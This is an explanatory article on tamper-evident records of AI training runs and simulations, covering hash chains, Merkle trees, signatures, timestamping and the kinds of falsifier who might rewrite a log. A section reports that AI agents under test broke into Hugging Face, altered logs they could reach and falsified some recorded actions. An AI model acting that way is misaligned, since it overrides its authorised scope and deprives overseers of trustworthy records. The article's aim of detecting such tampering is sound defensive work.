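# Tamper-evident records of AI models and simulations, and the rules for changing them

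## What a recorded model history is and who might falsify it

A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A training program adjusts these weights step by step to fit a stream of data, and nobody can tell from the finished file what that data was. Simulations have the same problem. A forecast flood level does not by itself show what went into the long computation that produced it.

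A recorded history is an ordered list of the materials and decisions that led to the present form of a model or simulation. It is useful to an outsider only if the people who keep it cannot quietly rewrite it. This is why there is interest in tamper-evident histories, which are designed so that a change leaves a sign a checker can find.

### What goes into the record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives a detailed list of what a language model's history records. For the training text, the history records where each part came from, under what licence, how the developer filtered it, and which exact version went into training. For the training run, it records the code version, the settings, the random seed (the number that starts the program's pseudo-random choices) and the checkpoints (saved states of the model in training).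 It then records test results, releases, and every later change to the prompts and safety filters around the released model.

They also want human decisions in the same list. An approval to use a dataset, a waiver of a normal control or a statement about licensing gets its own entry, with the name of the person who decided, the reason and the scope. Ordinary experiment-tracking software is good at logging settings and scores but often omits who approved a change and why. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators have to piece together the approvals from configuration files and email threads.

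For the training run alone, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines a narrower record, the "training transcript", which consists of the settings and random seed, the data in the order it was used, and intermediate copies of the weights. The settings and ordered data determine the final weights almost completely, but hardware noise keeps any two runs from ending with exactly the same weights (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, 2023).

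The record of a simulation needs the starting state, the random seed, the inputs that arrive during the run, the software version and some snapshots, which are saved states from during the run. In a flood model, the starting state might be the terrain and the water level on the first day, and the inputs might be each day's rainfall. With this record, a second party can usually rerun the simulation and get the same snapshots, or very similar ones.

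### Why someone would want it to read differently

The most obvious motive for falsifying a record is to hide a broken rule. Choi and colleagues center their problem on a developer that trains on data forbidden by a regulator or a contract, then claims to have used something else. They assume that this developer lies only if it expects to get away with it. If they are right, a good chance of exposure may be enough to deter lying, even if the record doesn't make it impossible.

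Researchers also have motives to falsify records. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, worry about undeclared data in academic work, including test questions that end up in the training set and inflate the score. A consultant who has run a flood model with 500 different seeds may want to keep only the run in which the dam holds. Some reasons for keeping a list of training data short have nothing to do with wrongdoing. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to disclose detailed information about their training datasets. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets (National Law Review, *The Unmaking of Grok*, 2026).

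Records of training data can become evidence in copyright suits. Authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why the company had deleted datasets made from LibGen, a library of pirated books. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) reports that OpenAI first gave "non-use" as the reason and later claimed that its reasons were legally privileged. A magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over its lawyers' messages, which could bear on whether any infringement was wilful. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) explains that a finding of wilfulness brings higher damages. Another federal judge then set the order aside, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*.

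In July 2026 a group of newspapers went further and accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations false (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid as newspapers say ChatGPT was trained on stolen*, 2026), and in August it denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The dispute shows how much a case can depend on records that only the defendant holds.

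### A laboratory with something to hide

Suppose a laboratory trains a model for 10,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. This divides the training into 100 segments, each running from one recorded checkpoint to the next. For each segment, the laboratory writes one log entry with the data, the settings, the time and the checkpoints at either end. In segment 63, which covers steps 6,201 to 6,300, the laboratory used a dataset that it left out of its declaration to the regulator. The engineer on duty filled in entry 63 honestly, but months later the laboratory wants to change it.

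If the company only changes the dataset's name, entry 63 will pair an acceptable dataset with a checkpoint that this data would not have produced, and someone who replays the segment (runs it again and compares the result) may notice. The company could instead retrain without the original dataset from step 6,200 onwards, but it would have to redo 38 of the 100 segments and would end up with a different model from the one its customers already have.

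The trainer could also invent a history. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* warns that a trainer may be able to construct a second, false record that ends in exactly the same weights. In the crudest version, described by Choi and colleagues, the trainer claims that the run started from the finished weights. The falsification is also small, one segment in a hundred. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than the training itself will almost certainly miss a lie about only a few data points, and they aim their tests at larger lies.

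### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters. Its digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba; with a capital H, the digest begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can compute the digest and compare. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, or to recover an unknown file from its digest except by guessing. So the laboratory can log 64 characters in place of a checkpoint of many gigabytes, and if a single weight changes, the digest no longer matches. If the laboratory deletes the dataset of segment 63 and keeps the digest, an auditor can check any file that turns up later against it, but cannot recover what was in the original.

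A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer makes a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Say the head of testing signs the line "Checkpoint 100 passed the safety tests, 3 March". With the public key, anyone can confirm that the private key produced this signature for this exact line. If someone changes the 3 to a 4, the check fails. But a valid signature does not show who used the key or when. The date is part of the text, so someone who holds the key in June can sign a line dated March.

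A commitment lets someone fix a statement now and reveal it later. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv" and later gave the solution, *ut tensio sic vis* (as the extension, so the force). The modern version uses a digest. Before training, the laboratory picks the seed 7041, adds a long random string and gives the regulator the digest of the two together. After the run it reveals both, and the regulator recomputes the digest. Without the random string, the regulator could hash all 10,000 four-digit numbers and learn the seed at once. The laboratory can still try many seeds in private and commit to the one it likes best, because the commitment binds it only once the digest is delivered.

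None of these tools stops anybody from changing a file. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody can change, but *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, calls it impractical to prevent the alteration or destruction of records held by an untrustworthy keeper. An operating system can mark a file as append-only, so that programs can add lines but not alter old ones, but an administrator can remove the mark. Tamper-evidence is a more modest aim, and it depends on somebody checking the records. By Crosby and Wallach's definition, a log is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that a certain entry will escape audit, because the keeper can then alter that entry freely.

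### Four ways a record can be wrong

Someone may change an entry after it is recorded. For example, entry 63 names the undeclared dataset in January but a different one in June. The change can be detected only if someone outside the falsifier's control kept an earlier digest of the entry or of the whole log, because the log itself now holds only the June version.

An entry may be missing from a record because someone deleted it or because nobody wrote it. If each entry contains the digest of the one before it (a hash chain), deleting entry 63 breaks the link between 62 and 64. The chain can't reveal an entry that was never written, so a reader can notice the gap only by knowing what to expect. For example, a run of 10,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 should have 100 entries, so 99 would suggest that one is missing. Most records have no such schedule, and a doubt about whether they are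 complete may rest on plausibility alone, which a digest can't settle. In one copyright case, Meta disclosed nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said that the likelihood of its having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

The date or the order may be wrong. For example, the laboratory may write an approval for the dataset in June and date it January. An outside timestamping service makes this harder. It receives a digest of the document, adds the time and signs the two together, without seeing the document itself. If the service is honest, the document existed by the time on the timestamp. This sets only the latest date the document could have been written, because an old document can get a new timestamp. To set the earliest possible date, the entry has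 to contain something that nobody could have known before then, such as the digest of the preceding entry.

Finally, an entry may be false when it is written. Suppose the engineer feeds the undeclared dataset into segment 63 and records the name of another. Every digest matches, the signature is valid and the date is right. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client can insert garbage, and their guarantee covers only what happens to an entry after it is inserted. Evidence of the false entry has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a replay of the segment, the storage system's record of which files the machines read, an invoice from the data vendor, or a person who was in the room.

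A laboratory that plans to cheat will therefore make a false entry at the start. The cryptography works best against a laboratory that makes an honest entry and later wants to change it. This protection is still valuable, because a dataset often becomes embarrassing only after a lawsuit or a new law, when the honest entry is already months old.

### Falsifiers, ranked by what they control

How much any of this helps depends on who wants to change the record. The table lists falsifiers from weakest to strongest, and each can also do what those above it can.

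| Falsifier | Controls | Could do to the record of segment 63 | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| User with file access | Project files, such as data lists and saved checkpoints | Swap the data list | The log, which still holds the old digest |
| Administrator | The machines, their clocks and the storage under the log | Rewrite the log and recompute its digests | Signing keys on a separate device; copies elsewhere |
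| Log keeper | The log and its signing key | Sign a new version of the history, or show different versions to different people (a split view) | Signed digests that outsiders already hold |
| Whole organisation | Training machines, staff and all internal keys | Write a false entry at the start, with paperwork to match | Records of suppliers, customers and outside witnesses |
| Colluding organisations | Some or all of those outside records too | Replace the outside copies and vouch for the new version | Anyone outside the group |

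Some designs that can detect tampering by a user fail against an administrator. Ojewale and colleagues published a small demonstration library that chains its entries with SHA-256 from a fixed first value and does not sign them. An administrator who edits entry 63 can recompute that digest and the 37 after it in well under a second, and the library's integrity check will pass. Their fuller design allows for signatures and for anchoring the log with an outside timestamping service, and its protection against an administrator comes mainly from those additions.

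Crosby and Wallach treat the log keeper as the potential falsifier. They trust clients only at the moment they submit entries, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Clients must pass the keeper's signed digests to auditors at once, so that a client who later colludes with the keeper cannot help roll back the log. Forward integrity, an older approach, makes the milder assumption that the keeper is honest until some moment of failure, and it protects only entries made before then. It therefore suits a break-in better than a laboratory that was never honest about segment 63.

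Liu and Sharma treat the whole organisation training the model as a possible falsifier. Their trainer controls the training script, the data, the memory and the storage, and may collude with the program that writes the proof. They assume it cannot break the cryptography or forge the behaviour of a small obfuscated program that signs the record. The second assumption depends on engineering, so it could fail. Choi and colleagues also do not assume that the falsifier is short of computing power. Earlier work on proving who trained a model guarded only against cheats who use less computing power than the original run, whereas a laboratory hiding a dataset may willingly use more.

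The assumption that one auditor is incorruptible may be false when organisations collude. If the laboratory, its auditor and every outside holder of a digest agree on a new history, the log will match it. Only a copy held by someone they forgot, or a replay by someone they do not control, could then reveal the change.

A person can also move from one rank to another. A user who steals the signing key has the log keeper's powers from that moment, and the user's signatures look the same as the log keeper's.

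## Deciding what to record and who writes it down

Cryptography protects only the entries that reach the log, so the laboratory has to decide beforehand which events to record, when to record them, and which person or machine writes each entry.

### From data collection to daily use

The table lists the events that Ojewale and colleagues want recorded, grouped by stage of a language model's life cycle. A separate column lists people's decisions.

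| Stage | Technical events | Decisions by people |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Each source, its licence and how the developer obtained it; filtering and removal of duplicates; the resulting dataset version | Permission to use a source; exceptions for sources that break a rule |
| Training | Start and end of the run; code version, settings and seed; each checkpoint | Permission to start a large run |
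| Taking over another developer's model | Its name and exact version; where it came from; licence limits | Intended and excluded uses; who answers for the result |
| Adapting the model | Data for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task); ratings from human reviewers; new prompts and tools | Permission to use the data |
| Testing | Scores, with the version of each test and script | Sign-off, with the limitations known at the time |
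| Releasing | Which version went live, when, where and with what settings | Approval and the user groups it covers; who may withdraw the version |
| Running | Regular checks, safety filters that fired, incidents, updates | What to do about an incident, and why |

The start and end of a run need separate entries. Otherwise the consultant who ran a flood model with 500 seeds could log one run and throw away the rest. If every start is logged, readers will see 500 starts but only one reported result, and will ask about the other runs. Simulations also have events with no counterpart in the table, such as a replaced rainfall series or a restart from a snapshot after a crash.

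The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* warns that a large project can produce terabytes of logs and files, that careful record-keeping may slow development, and that the log may reveal proprietary techniques. For very frequent events, such as single user requests, Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging only digests and shortened summaries, with a pointer to a fuller internal log that fewer people can access. This also limits the personal data in a log that is hard to correct later. As a rough rule, an event deserves a full entry if someone would need it to repeat the work, or if a person could have rejected it.

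### Why approvals go in the same log

If a laboratory files its approvals separately from its training records, it is hard to tell whether an approval covered what happened. Suppose the laboratory's rules forbid training on any dataset that its lawyers have not reviewed. On 1 January the head of data waives the rule for one dataset for ten days, and training segment 63 uses that dataset on 14 January. The email archive holds a genuine waiver and the training software shows a normal segment, so neither record looks wrong by itself. If both are in one log, a reader can see that the waiver had expired before the segment used the dataset.

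A program can look for such cases too. Ojewale and colleagues propose a shared format to which each industry can add its own rules. One example, for high-risk systems, is a rule that allows a deployment entry only after an approval for that deployment. The program would check only that the approval exists, so it wouldn't detect whether the approver had opened the test report. Ojewale and colleagues also concede that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

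Here is a complete entry for segment 63, as the engineer on duty might have honestly filed it. It has the core fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose, plus a sequence number. The digests are made up and shortened.

```
event_id:       run-07/segment-063
sequence:       63
timestamp:      2026-01-14T03:12:40Z
system:         training cluster 2
actor:          engineer on duty, staff no. 218
event_type:     SegmentCompleted
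model_id:       model-a
dataset_id:     novels-b, version 3
deployment_id:  none
details:
  steps:              6,201 to 6,300
  code version:       4e1f9a2
  settings file:      digest 77b0...c415
  random seed:        7041
  data order:         digest 5d08...91ac
  checkpoint before:  digest e63a...204f
  checkpoint after:   digest 18c7...b9d2
  permission:         waiver W-12
prev_hash:      a94d...6670
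curr_hash:      03fe...d81b
sig:            signature with the engineer's key
```

The "checkpoint before" is the same file as the "checkpoint after" of segment 62, so the segments join end to end. If a checkpoint consists of many files, the digest here would be that of a manifest, a signed list of those files. The two fields ending in "hash" link this entry to the one before it. The sequence number counts only segments. Waivers are numbered separately, so an extra waiver doesn't change segment 63's number.

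Some of these fields are stronger evidence than others. The dataset's name is a label that the engineer typed, and the engineer could just as easily have typed "novels-a". The digest of the data order identifies a file that lists every training example in the order it was used. If the laboratory keeps that file and the data, an auditor can check the label against them.

### Before the action, after it, or as a condition of it

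An entry written before an action records the intention to take it. If the cluster crashes at step 6,250, the log shows a start without an end, and an auditor can ask what happened. But this entry can't include the digest of the finished checkpoint, which doesn't exist yet. An entry written after the action can include the digest, but a crash may prevent it from being written, or somebody who dislikes the result may decide not to log it. Writing one entry before the action and another after it addresses most of these problems.

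The stricter choice is to block each action until its entry is in the log. For example, the storage server could refuse to release a dataset until the log confirms it has an entry naming that dataset. Engineers could then skip the entry only by deliberately bypassing this check. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends something similar for AI agents, programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions. It argues that a separate policy layer should make and record each authorisation, and that the model's own reasoning should play no part. The drawback is that work stops whenever the log fails.

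This arrangement also depends on the confirmation being true. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines when a program may tell its caller that a record exists. An operating system usually accepts new data into memory first and writes it to the disk a little later. If the program reports success but the power fails before the data reaches the disk, the action has gone ahead and its record is lost. Hashes and signatures don't help, because the entry they would protect no longer exists.

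Beshane built a prototype that checks requests to an AI system against a fixed policy, records each decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the record has reached storage yet. The measurements below come from an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers.

| Before it answers, the program | Median wait | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| checks the policy and records nothing | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
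| also signs a record but does not wait for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,200 |
| also waits until the disk confirms the record | 16 ms | 240 |

At the middle rate, a power failure that wiped out one second of unsaved records would erase about 27,000 records. Waiting for the disk to save records prevents this loss but makes the program more than a hundred times slower. Adding workers did not help, because every record needs the next number in the sequence and the workers queue for it. With eight workers instead of one, the rate stayed at about 243 decisions per second and the median wait rose from 4 to 32 milliseconds.

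A hundred entries at 16 milliseconds each add less than two seconds to a training run, so the laboratory has no good reason to skip the wait. A chat service with thousands of requests per second has more reason to skip it, and might save its records in batches.

Beshane's figures come from one machine and one simple policy, and other disks may behave differently. They replace performance figures from a previous paper on the same system. Beshane reports that the released prototype did not reproduce those earlier figures. The guarantee covers a machine crash but not the loss of the disk, because the prototype keeps no remote copy.

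### Gaps that show and gaps that don't

Sequence numbers are the simplest protection against missing entries. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it checks that the stored records are numbered from zero without gaps, and it rejects the log if any are missing. It also stops altogether if it fails to write a record, because continuing with the next number would leave a gap that nobody could later distinguish from a deletion.

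But a keeper who deletes entry 63 can renumber the ones after it. The keeper can also cut entries off the end, since a log cut short at entry 95 looks the same as one that has only reached 95. A count held elsewhere can reveal these deletions. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging package for AI agents, recommends that an outside party regularly store the number of records along with the latest digest. If a regulator noted 63 segment entries on the morning of 14 January, a log that later shows only 62 up to that time is missing one.

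Idle periods need their own entries, because a gap in the record could otherwise mean either that nothing happened or that the recorder was off. Suppose the recorder writes "no training job running" every ten minutes whenever the cluster is idle. If someone switches it off from 2:00 to 3:30 one night, about nine entries will be missing. The cause may be a harmless network fault, but the gap shows which hour and a half to ask about. The laboratory could fill in the missing entries the next day, so the count of entries has to be sent outside the laboratory promptly.

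None of this reveals an event that the recorder never captured. An engineer could start a training job with a private script that doesn't contact the recorder. The job uses no sequence number, so the outside count still matches the log. If the recorder bases its idle reports on the official job list, those reports continue too. Beshane explicitly excludes requests that bypass the guarded entry point, and the Infosecurity Magazine piece notes that a logging standard doesn't prove that anyone captured the relevant events. Any sign of the private job has to come from outside the log, such as the electricity bill.

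### Keeping a system away from its own log

The training program has most of the facts about segment 63, but it is safer to have a recorder write the log file on a separate machine with different administrators. A program that can write to a file can usually overwrite it too, and so can anyone who controls the program. With a separate recorder, the training program can submit entries but cannot change or delete them.

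An AI agent may try to change the record of its own behavior. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in that test looked for ways to alter their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions. According to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, the agents did change some logs they could access. OpenAI's transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators saw no successful edit of that source between 7 and 13 July.

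About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale. A separate recorder can't correct an entry that was false when it arrived, so where possible it should use evidence other than the system's own account, such as the storage server's list of delivered files. This helps when a program or a single engineer falsifies entries, but not when the whole laboratory is dishonest, because the laboratory also controls the storage server.

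### Which logs survived the Hugging Face intrusion

After the intrusion, investigators could use only the logs they recovered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an analysis of the "full" log of the attacker's actions, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), was more cautious. In the summary that Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company states that it retrieved "some of the agent logs" and matched them with its own platform's logs. It recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, but the number of missing actions can't be determined from that count. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action per minute would need twelve days without a break to read the recovered actions.

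Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's records. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts in mid-August, after the investigators pointed out that the earlier material was incomplete. Even then, a small fraction of the activity was missing from the data.

A security company with no role in either organisation's logs held a third, much smaller collection. The company says in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* that its monitoring service listed 544 objects the agents had left in public places and retrieved 510 of them. The objects cover eight hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

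### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes software for screening job applicants. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is in use. Ojewale and colleagues read this as calling for logs that let regulators check whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose and legal obligations.

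The article doesn't require tamper evidence. Its wording alone would allow a provider to use an ordinary file that any administrator can edit. The article also mainly covers systems in operation, so a training log like the laboratory's may fall outside it. Even a log much stronger than the article requires may not settle the legal question, and Beshane does not claim that the prototype complies with the Act.

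The duty does not apply yet. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

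## Chaining the entries so that a later change shows

If the entries were kept in an ordinary file, as Article 12 would allow, the laboratory could change "novels-b" to "novels-a" in entry 63 without leaving any sign of the edit for a later reader. A hash chain makes this edit harder to hide because each entry's digest also covers the previous entry's digest.

### Editing entry 63 in a hash chain

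Crosby and Wallach give the formula for a hash chain:

```
C[i] = H( C[i-1] ‖ X[i] )
```

Here X[i] is the text of entry i, C[i] is its digest, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. Suppose the log holds only the 100 segment entries. Then C[63] depends on C[62] and the text of entry 63, C[64] depends on C[63] and the text of entry 64, and so on, so the last digest, C[100], depends on every character in the log.

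The table shows what happens to the digests (again made up) when the laboratory changes the dataset's name in entry 63 and recomputes the chain.

| Entry | Digest before the edit | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 5e20...b7c4 | 5e20...b7c4 |
| 62 | a94d...6670 | a94d...6670 |
| 63 | 03fe...d81b | 7c12...0e95 |
| 64 | b5d0...43aa | e981...6f27 |
| 65 to 99 | | all different |
| 100 | 91f3...c05e | 2ab8...d714 |

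If a falsifier changes only the dataset's name in entry 63, the entry's text no longer matches the digest stored beside it. If they replace that digest too, it no longer matches the copy in entry 64. They can correct the copy, but this changes the digest of entry 64, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 65. A falsifier who continues all the way to entry 100 leaves no mismatch in the file. Then only someone who kept the old digest of entry 100 can tell that the log changed, and they would need an old copy of the log to find out where.

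A hash function works on bytes, so every program has to write a given entry as exactly the same bytes. JSON, a common text format for logs, doesn't fix the order of the fields or the way to write a decimal number. Two programs could therefore compute different digests for the same unaltered entry and raise a false alarm. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by using a binary format with strict rules for field order and decimal numbers.

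### Two thousand alterations, all found

Chaining takes very little time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that chains the steps of AI-assisted work, such as the documents that a model retrieved, the model's output and a person's sign-off. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to a plain list. That is 93 times slower, but waiting for the disk to confirm a record in Beshane's prototype took about 700 times longer than recording an event in AuditWeave. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

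Nakrani then tampered with chains in 2,000 randomised trials, 500 for each of four alterations: editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event, and inserting a forged one. The check caught all of them. The forged event is the subtlest case, because the forger can give it the correct digest of the event before it. But the next event still contains the digest of the event that originally preceded it, so the link breaks there.

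Nakrani acknowledges that the perfect score follows from the way the chain is built, and treats the trials as a check that the code works. The trials don't cover the case where a falsifier owns the log and recomputes every digest after the edit. Nakrani explicitly excludes this case and leaves the remedy, an outside copy of the last digest, to future work.

A chain alone can miss a change to its last event even if the falsifier recomputes nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, deliberately including the last two. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final event because no later event held its digest. Nakrani doesn't report which events the 500 deletions removed, so the perfect score there may depend on their positions.

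### A tree over eight entries

A chain is awkward for an outsider who wants to check only one entry. To confirm that entry 63 belongs to a 100-entry chain with a given final digest, the outsider needs the digest of entry 62 and the text of entries 63 to 100. The laboratory may not want to show the other 37. The amount of data also becomes a problem in a very large log. Crosby and Wallach calculate that checking a random event among 80 million in a chain requires 40 million digests on average, or about 800 megabytes.

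A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs far less. It hashes the entries, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single digest is left. The version used here is from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, also known as RFC 9162. It specifies public logs of website certificates, the files that vouch for a site's identity, so that the owner of a site can notice a certificate that somebody else obtained in its name. The tree has two rules:

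```
digest of an entry = H( 0x00 ‖ entry )
digest of a pair   = H( 0x01 ‖ left digest ‖ right digest )
```

The leading bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from pairs of digests. Without them, someone could join two digests from inside the tree and present the result as an entry with a valid proof.

Suppose the laboratory's log has only eight entries, for segments 57 to 64. Below, L63 is the digest of entry 63, and N61-62 is the digest above the pair of entries 61 and 62.

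```
                        N57-64
                 /                  \
            N57-60                  N61-64
           /      \                /      \
      N57-58      N59-60      N61-62      N63-64
      /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
    L57   L58   L59   L60   L61   L62   L63   L64
```

The top digest, N57-64, depends on all eight entries. The laboratory signs it together with the number of entries, and the signed result is the log head.

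### Proving that entry 63 is in the log

A customer has the log head and wants to know whether entry 63 is in the log. The laboratory sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which here consists of the three digests L64, N61-62 and N57-60. The customer computes the rest:

```
L63    = H( 0x00 ‖ entry 63 )
N63-64 = H( 0x01 ‖ L63    ‖ L64 )
N61-64 = H( 0x01 ‖ N61-62 ‖ N63-64 )
N57-64 = H( 0x01 ‖ N57-60 ‖ N61-64 )
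```

If the last result matches the log head, entry 63 is in the log, in seventh place. If the laboratory had sent a version that names "novels-a", L63 and every line after it would be different. To hide the change, the laboratory would have to find other digests that still lead to the same log head, which would mean breaking the hash function.

The customer doesn't see the other seven entries. There is still a small leak, because a customer who can guess the exact text of entry 64 can confirm the guess by comparing its digest with L64.

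### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof uses a single log head, so it can't show whether the laboratory rewrote the log between one head and the next. A consistency proof can show this. For example, a regulator who collected one log head when the log had six entries, up to segment 62, and another when it had eight could use a consistency proof to check whether the laboratory rewrote the log in between.

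Six entries don't fill a tree evenly. The specification's rule is to put the largest possible power of two on the left, as long as something remains for the right, so the six entries split into four and two. The old log head is therefore the digest of N57-60 and N61-62, and both of these also appear in the larger tree. The laboratory sends three digests, N61-62, N63-64 and N57-60, and the regulator computes both heads from them:

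```
old head = H( 0x01 ‖ N57-60 ‖ N61-62 )

N61-64   = H( 0x01 ‖ N61-62 ‖ N63-64 )
new head = H( 0x01 ‖ N57-60 ‖ N61-64 )
```

If both results match the heads the regulator collected, the first six entries are the same in both versions of the log. If the laboratory had edited entry 62 in the meantime, the regulator would need different values of N61-62 to get the old and new heads.

This proof does not cover entry 63, which the laboratory wrote after it gave out the old head. Until it gave out the new head, the laboratory could have edited that entry without the proof showing it. To catch an edit to entry 63, the regulator needs one head made after the original entry but before the edit, and another made after the edit. Catching edits therefore depends as much on how often outsiders collect log heads as on the mathematics.

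Doubling the number of entries adds only about one digest to either proof. For a million entries, an inclusion proof has about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof may need one more digest. The laboratory's own log of 100 entries hardly needs a tree, unless the laboratory wants to show single entries and keep the rest private. Crosby and Wallach think that chains are workable if there are few events or if every auditor receives all of them anyway.

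### The history tree behind this design

Crosby and Wallach published this kind of log in 2009 and called it a history tree. Laurie and colleagues describe their tree as essentially the same, except in how it handles trees that are not full. In both designs, once a part of the tree is full, its digest never changes. In the example, N57-60 became final when the laboratory logged segment 60. The log keeper can therefore reconstruct the log head from any earlier moment by ignoring the later entries, and a proof can reuse the finished digests.

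Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on four million system messages from 13 servers in their department, which they replayed 20 times to get 80 million. An inclusion proof for a random event took about 3,100 bytes. A consistency proof took between 1,200 and 2,500 bytes, depending on how far apart the two versions were. These proofs are larger than digests alone would be, partly because every point in the tree also carried 20 bytes of search labels. The labels also let a keeper delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted. The tree occupied 13.6 gigabytes, almost as much as the messages themselves.

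| Task | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Adding events and signing each new log head | 1,750 |
| Adding events, with the signing done on other hardware | 10,500 |
| Inclusion proofs for recent events, held in memory | 8,600 |
| Inclusion proofs for events anywhere on the disk | 32 |

Signing took 83% of the processing time for a new event. The rate in the last row is low because the disk had to find scattered pieces of the tree. The measurements were made on one core of an ordinary 2.4 GHz processor, so current machines should be faster.

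### When the owner rewrites the log

Neither a chain nor a tree protects a log from its owner if nobody else has a log head. The laboratory can edit entry 63, recompute the digests from there on and sign a new log head. For a million entries, the hashing would take less than a minute at Nakrani's speed, and signing them all would take about eight minutes on Crosby and Wallach's old machine. Every proof from the new log will pass, because the checker compares it with the new heads. The engineer's signature on entry 63 is an obstacle only if the laboratory can't get the engineer's key.

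Cutting off the end of the chain is even easier. If the laboratory deletes entries 63 to 100, the other 62 still form a valid chain, and it doesn't have to recompute anything. It can then write a new entry 63 and continue from there. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that can check its log against an outside digest and entry count. The system can also mix a secret key into the chain. This stops someone who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key, but it wouldn't stop the laboratory's managers, who would have it.

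The remedy is to put a log head beyond the owner's control, preferably with outside signatures on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by creating alternative versions of their log that split off from the original at ten different points. Checks of the chain and the tree found nothing wrong, because each version was internally consistent. But when they compared the alternative versions with digests they had previously published on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, they found a mismatch in all ten cases.

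### Destroying old keys to limit an intruder

An intruder has a disadvantage that the owner doesn't have, which is arriving late. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, use this to protect the entries written before a break-in. Their logging machine gives each entry a message authentication code, which is like a digest except that computing it takes a secret key. After each entry, the machine hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one:

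```
code for entry j = MAC( A[j], C[j] )
A[j+1]           = H( A[j] )
```

Here A[j] is the key for entry j, and C[j] is the entry's digest in the chain. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so someone who has A[81] can compute A[82] and all later keys but not A[80].

Suppose the laboratory's recorder works this way and has given a copy of its first key to a trusted machine elsewhere. An intruder who takes over the recorder after entry 80 finds A[81] and can forge entry 81 and everything after it. But to change the dataset in entry 63, the intruder would need A[63], which no longer exists on the recorder. The trusted machine can still compute A[63] from the first key, so it will detect a wrong code. The recorder has to send the first key at the start, because otherwise an intruder could discard the whole log and begin another with a new key.

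The trusted machine can also forge entries, since it can compute every key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography instead, so people can check the log without being able to write to it.

An intruder who deletes the latest entries can still escape notice. Suppose the intruder breaks in at entry 80 and wants to remove entries 71 to 80, which could show how the break-in happened. Entries 1 to 70 keep their valid codes, and the trusted machine may have no record that later entries existed. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found this weakness in several earlier designs, including Schneier and Kelsey's. Their own design combines each new code into a single running code and destroys the separate ones. The intruder then finds only the combined code for entries 1 to 80 and can't remove the last ten entries' codes from it.

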